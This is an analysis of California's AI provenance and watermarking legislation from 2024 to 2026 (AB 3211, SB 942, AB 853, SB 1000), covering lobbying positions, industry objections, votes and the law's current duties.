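But the profile omits Adobe's support for AB 3211, which CalMatters records on the bill's own page. This is probably because the profile combines entries for "Adobe System", "Adobe Systems" and "Adobe Systems, Inc", while the bill's list of supporters has "Adobe". CalMatters warns that government sources don't use standard names for organisations and that its staff have to judge which entries belong together. Testimony listed under "Adobe" could also be missing.

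The same problem could affect a search for Adobe's lobbying reports, so it is safer to search under both the old and new company names. The California Secretary of State's *Lobbying Directory* for 2023 and 2024 lists lobbyists with their employers, so it would be a sensible place to look for the people involved.

Two of the missing reports would be especially useful for dating Adobe's work on AB 3211. If the report for April to June named the bill, it would show that Adobe was working on it independently within weeks of its trade group's attack, and before any technology company had publicly endorsed it. If the bill first appeared in the report for July to September, Adobe more likely got involved only after the text had begun to change in its favor. The amounts would be less useful, because each quarter's total would also cover every other bill and agency decision Adobe had lobbied on.

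## Who opposed the bills, and what happened to each?

Four business groups wrote to lawmakers as a coalition to oppose both bills in 2024: TechNet, NetChoice, the California Chamber of Commerce and the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA). Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group, opposed only AB 3211. In April it told the Assembly privacy committee that it would support the bill if Wicks amended it, according to the committee analysis that CalMatters reproduces, but by June it opposed the bill. Its reasons are unclear because Senate staff quoted only the business coalition in their floor analyses. Oakland Privacy supported SB 942, so it evidently had no objection to marking AI content in general.

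### The arguments

The coalition's objection to watermarking text was well founded. In April TechNet told the Senate that "there isn't a program that can watermark text". By 11 June it had softened this claim, writing that the technique was "still in its infancy" (TechNet, 2024). The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff pointed out that Google had announced in May that SynthID could mark AI-written text. But the announcement didn't prove that the marks survive editing, and lawmakers eventually took text out of both bills.

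The coalition also argued that marks are too easy to remove or forge. It cited University of Maryland researchers who had broken every watermarking method then available and inserted fake marks into real images. Wicks replied that no system is perfect, but that combining watermarks with testing, disclosures and analysis of users' behaviour would make deception much harder and riskier. Her argument is more convincing for careless or casual deceivers than for determined ones. The coalition conceded that provenance tools "help good faith actors act virtuously". That benefit arguably justifies a duty on AI companies, though it would not stop election fraud.

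Hyperdimensional's newsletter article on the mid-2024 text, *California's Other Big AI Bill*, warned of a false sense of security, arguing that someone could strip the mark from a fake and a platform would then label the fake as authentic. This overstates the risk from stripping, because a platform that found no provenance data would have had to label the file as having unknown provenance. Forgery was the more serious danger, because a platform could have labeled a fake with a forged camera mark "nonsynthetic".

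Platforms objected that they could not reliably detect content from other companies' AI tools. The coalition wanted the law to separate "first-party" content, made with a platform's own generator, from "third-party" content that users bring from elsewhere. CITED, the bill's sponsor, answered that platforms could rely on the provenance data in other companies' watermarks. Judiciary staff noted that Meta had already promised to label images when it could detect standard AI indicators. Reading an existing mark is far easier than detecting AI content that has none. The June version of AB 3211 required platforms to do both, so the objection was a good one until August, when the Senate removed the duty to find unmarked AI content.

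The coalition predicted that people would stop noticing labels if they saw them everywhere, and complained that AB 3211 treated all AI content, including art and satire, as risky. The coalition wanted lawmakers to punish misuse instead. CITED replied that factual labels would let people judge for themselves what to trust. Neither side offered evidence about how people respond to labels.

TechNet compared AB 3211's penalties with those in AB 2839, a bill about election deepfakes. Under AB 2839, someone who deliberately spread a deceptive election video would have faced a claim for damages, while a platform doing its best to comply with AB 3211 could have owed 5% of its global revenue. Wicks responded by cutting the penalties in AB 3211, and the Senate cut them again in August.

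Critics also thought AB 3211 covered too many people. Hyperdimensional pointed out that the mid-2024 text had no size threshold, so it would have applied to a graduate student building a small model to predict DNA sequences. It also said that developers of open-source models could not keep the required database of outputs, because they cannot see what other people generate with their models. The August rewrite dropped the database and no longer covered systems like the student's, but it still had no size threshold.

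Finally, the coalition wanted California to wait for federal standards, which President Biden had asked the Commerce Department to develop. CITED replied that Congress had failed to act and that a California law could lead to change across the country.

Some of the coalition's complaints were out of date. In its June letter on AB 3211, it objected to a passage, no longer in the bill, about checking users' government identification. In its letter on SB 942 the same day, TechNet still described the public registry of AI companies, which the Senate had removed in May, and criticised the bill's "standards for large online platforms", although SB 942 had none. TechNet also said its members were still reviewing the bill because there were so many AI bills to read.

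### Why the coalition split its position

On 24 August TechNet (2024) told Senator Becker that the coalition was now neutral on SB 942. It said recent amendments and a delayed start had eased its concerns about technical feasibility and the integrity of AI systems. Two days later, the four people who had signed that statement also signed a letter maintaining the coalition's opposition to AB 3211.

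The duties that remained in each bill explain the difference better than the later start does. The later start can't be the whole explanation, because AB 3211 was due to begin six months after SB 942.

| Subject of complaint | SB 942 in late August | AB 3211 in late August |
|---|---|---|
| Marks on text | Removed | Removed |
| Other companies' AI content | No duty on platforms | Platforms had to read provenance data and label uploads |
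| Cameras and phones | No duty | Every new recording device had to offer provenance data |
| Results of security tests | No duty to report | Full reports to the Department of Technology |
| Penalties | $5,000 per day | Reduced to at most $100,000 per violation |

In its 26 August letter on AB 3211, TechNet no longer mentioned text, penalties or identity checks, apparently because the amendments had dealt with those complaints. It focused on platforms, cameras and test reports. It wrote that labelling images might be close to feasible, but that the technology for video and audio was not ready. It suggested that each manufacturer offer at least one device with provenance features, instead of adding them to every device. It also wanted companies to be able to remove sensitive details from the test reports, since attackers could use a list of a system's weaknesses.

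The request about test reports was reasonable, and granting it would have weakened the bill only slightly. The objection to platform duties was harder to settle because those duties were the main provisions in AB 3211 that SB 942 lacked. Without them, platforms would not have had to show provenance data, and people would have had to look it up themselves with an AI company's checking tool.

The letter of 24 August also explains why Senate staff listed no opposition to SB 942 late that month. CalMatters' table lists the four groups as opponents because it records their earlier position.

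The amendments also seem to have changed who supported AB 3211. A Senate list of supporters verified on 15 August includes the watermarking company Steg.AI but not Adobe, OpenAI or Digimarc, which all appear on the list verified on 25 August. Adobe therefore probably registered its support between those dates, around the time of the rewrite, and is unlikely to have sent a letter of support in July.

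### AB 3211 dies without a Senate vote

The Assembly passed AB 3211 62 to 0 on 22 May 2024. In the Senate, it passed the Judiciary Committee 8 to 2, the Governmental Organization Committee 10 to 2 and the Appropriations Committee 4 to 2. Becker, who introduced SB 942, voted for it in Appropriations.

On 31 August, the last day of the session, the Senate moved the bill to the inactive file at Senator Gonzalez's request. The bill died when the session ended, without a vote by the full Senate. The official history gives no reason for the move, and the request doesn't show what Gonzalez thought of the bill. CCIA, which opposed the bill, wrote in its *California Capitol Closeout* (2024) that it "was ultimately halted in the Senate" and that its breadth and complexity would have made it hard to implement. CCIA did not say that this was why the bill stopped.

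Opponents of AB 3211 may have expected it to fail. In the letter of 26 August, TechNet presented its concerns "in anticipation of those conversations next year". This may have been ordinary politeness, or a guess that Wicks would want further legislation even if the bill passed, but the wording is odd for a bill that could have reached the governor within a week.

Cost may have played a part, although nothing in the record shows that it did. The Senate Appropriations Committee warned of "unknown, potentially significant costs" to the Department of Technology, in the tens of millions of dollars a year. The department's own itemised request was much smaller, at about $1.6 million in the first year and $3.1 million a year after that, mostly for 14 new positions, consultants and training. The department warned that outside experts could cost two to three times as much as its own staff, but the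 listed items still do not add up to tens of millions.

The estimate was also out of date by the end of August. Committee staff wrote it for the June version, which would have required the department to write regulations. The August version dropped that requirement, but Senate staff repeated the estimate unchanged.

### SB 942 becomes law

SB 942 passed more easily. The Assembly approved it 73 to 0 on 28 August, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes the next day. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 19 September 2024.

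LegiScan's *Votes* (2024) lists the final Senate vote as 35 to 2 in its table of roll calls but 34 to 2 in its status line. The legislature probably updated the count after first posting it, which would make 35 to 2 the final count. The official history of a later bill, SB 1000, likewise lists a single vote as both 39 to 0 and 40 to 0. The difference in the Senate count did not affect the result.

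### AB 853 revives the platform and camera duties

Wicks returned in 2025 with another bill sponsored by CITED, AB 853, which added to Becker's law instead of creating a separate one. The bill delayed the start of SB 942 from 1 January to 2 August 2026 and brought back duties for platforms and camera makers, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 853* (2025). According to the California Legislature, the Assembly passed an earlier version by 58 to 2, and the final version became law on 13 October 2025.

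From 1 January 2027, large online platforms must check content for provenance data that follows widely adopted specifications, tell users when it is available and let them inspect it. They must not knowingly strip that data if keeping it is technically feasible. AB 3211's final text had no such ban, although Adobe had asked Congress for one in 2023 and another California bill, AB 1791, had proposed one in 2024. Senate staff's summary of AB 853 does not mention an "unknown provenance" label for other uploads.

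AB 853's camera rules require new devices to embed latent disclosures by default, where feasible, while AB 3211 would only have required manufacturers to offer the option. But AB 853 gives manufacturers more time, since these rules apply only to devices first produced for sale from 2028. Starting in 2027, websites that offer AI systems for download must not knowingly provide systems that fail to add the required disclosures.

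The Attorney General and local government lawyers enforce these duties, with the same $5,000 daily penalty as in SB 942. The state Department of Justice expected AB 853 to cost it about $1 million or less, far below the estimate for AB 3211. That is partly because AB 853 did not require the Department of Technology to build a new team.

TechNet and CCIA opposed AB 853, along with the Consumer Technology Association, the Recording Industry Association of America and California Civil Liberties Advocacy. The Consumer Technology Association argued that the legislature was acting before compliance tools were ready. In TechNet's *Floor Alert*, the coalition noted that C2PA was still developing its standards and that SB 942 had not yet taken effect. The coalition argued that rigid mandates could undermine the standards work.

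Consumer Reports argued the opposite, that the bill would speed up the adoption of voluntary standards such as C2PA, in a letter of support quoted in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 853* (2025). Both predictions are plausible. A mandate gives platforms a reason to adopt a standard they have been slow to use, but it also makes any faults in that standard more harmful.

Neither Adobe nor C2PA is on the Senate's list of supporters and opponents, which staff verified on 8 September 2025. Truepic, which co-founded C2PA with Adobe and other companies, is listed as a supporter.

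### SB 1000 rewrites the law

Becker introduced SB 1000 in February 2026 to fix problems in his own law before it began, but the bill did not pass in time. The original rules took effect on 2 August, a date chosen to match the European Union's, according to Piedmont Exedra's *California begins enforcing new transparency rules for AI-generated online content*. The Assembly passed SB 1000 by 72 to 0 on 25 August. The Senate, which had passed an earlier version by 33 to 1, approved the final text two days later. Newsom signed it on 30 September, and it took effect immediately.

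The final text, which CalMatters (2026) reproduces, made three main changes.

Under SB 1000, a covered provider is anyone who produces a generative AI system that the public can use in California, however many users it has. Senate staff explained that the old threshold of one million monthly users left out people who download and modify open-source systems. Becker argued that adding provenance data costs little compared with developing a model. Removing the threshold brought back the broad coverage that critics had attacked in AB 3211, although SB 1000 applies only to images, video and audio, and only as far as marking is technically feasible.

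AI companies no longer have to offer users a manifest disclosure, which is a visible or audible label. Becker worried that such labels lead people to assume that anything without one is real. ForensicVB, a company that supported the bill, cited reports that people were labelling real images of child sexual abuse as AI-generated so that investigators would give the images less attention. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026) records that CITED objected to the change because a visible label is the easiest way for an ordinary person to learn where something came from.

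CITED has a good point, because a latent disclosure helps only people who use a checking tool or a platform that displays the information. Platforms have no duty to display it until 2027. But the old law only required companies to offer the label, and someone who wanted to deceive people would have declined it.

The law now defines provenance data as information in a format that complies with, or can work with, "widely adopted specifications adopted by an established standards-setting body". Latent disclosures must also be compatible with widely recognised industry standards. Becker wanted to close a gap between the two earlier laws. AB 853 only required platforms to read data that followed common standards, but under SB 942 an AI company might have used a format that platforms could not read. SB 1000 doesn't name C2PA, the obvious candidate, and a court could still have to decide what counts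 as "widely adopted" or "established".

Several smaller changes also matter in practice:

- A latent disclosure must now state whether the AI system created the content or only altered it.
- Cropping, resizing, colour changes and other minor edits do not trigger the marking duty.
- A company can direct users to another firm's checking tool instead of providing its own.
- A company that knows a licensee has broken the rules must end the licence or send a warning within 72 hours. It does not have to monitor licensees.
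- The exemption for entertainment now covers only video games. The old version also covered television, streaming, films and "interactive experiences".

Disability Rights California was concerned about people who cannot speak, such as some with the nerve disease ALS, and who use an AI voice in everyday conversation. It argued that marking this speech as AI-generated would misdescribe it and could reveal a person's disability. Becker feared that people would use a permanent exemption to deceive others, so the law exempts systems designed mainly as assistive technology only until 2029. A company that falsely claims to qualify faces a penalty of $50,000 a day.

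TechNet, which had opposed AB 3211 and AB 853, took a "support if amended" position in June 2026. It praised the bill for using latent disclosures instead of "unfeasible manifest labeling requirements". In 2024 it had asked lawmakers to prioritize disclosure to consumers while watermarking matured, so its preference had more or less reversed. It also wanted an exemption for sales to businesses, but the final text does not contain one.

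CalMatters lists no position by Adobe or C2PA on SB 1000. Staff quoted the opinion of a company, ForensicVB, that the bill's approach was consistent with C2PA's specifications, but this was not an endorsement from C2PA.

### The law in December 2026

| Who must act | Main duty | Start |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies with over 1 million monthly users | Add latent disclosures and provide a free checking tool | 2 August 2026 |
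| Other makers of public AI systems | The same | 30 September 2026 |
| Large online platforms | Find, show and preserve standard provenance data | 1 January 2027 |
| Websites that host AI systems for download | Not knowingly offer systems that omit the disclosures | 1 January 2027 |
| Camera and phone makers | Embed latent disclosures by default | Devices first produced for sale from 1 January 2028 |
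| Makers of assistive AI systems | Add latent disclosures that identify the system as assistive | 1 January 2029 |

*California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (Office of Senator Josh Becker, 2026) gives a start date one day earlier than the statute's. It quotes the chairs of the European group that drafted the EU's code on marking AI content, who said the California law played an "instrumental role" in their negotiations.

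The legislative records mention no enforcement action or court challenge under the law, but they might not include one, since lawsuits appear in court files. Any case filed in August or September 2026 may have been short-lived, because SB 1000 ends earlier suits over conduct that the revised law allows, such as a company's failure to offer manifest disclosures during those two months. Constitutional challenges are a more serious possibility. Courts have blocked two other California laws from 2024, AB 2655 and AB 2839, which restricted election deepfakes. A challenge to the transparency law would need different arguments, because it mostly requires companies to attach and preserve information rather than limiting what people can post, as those laws did.
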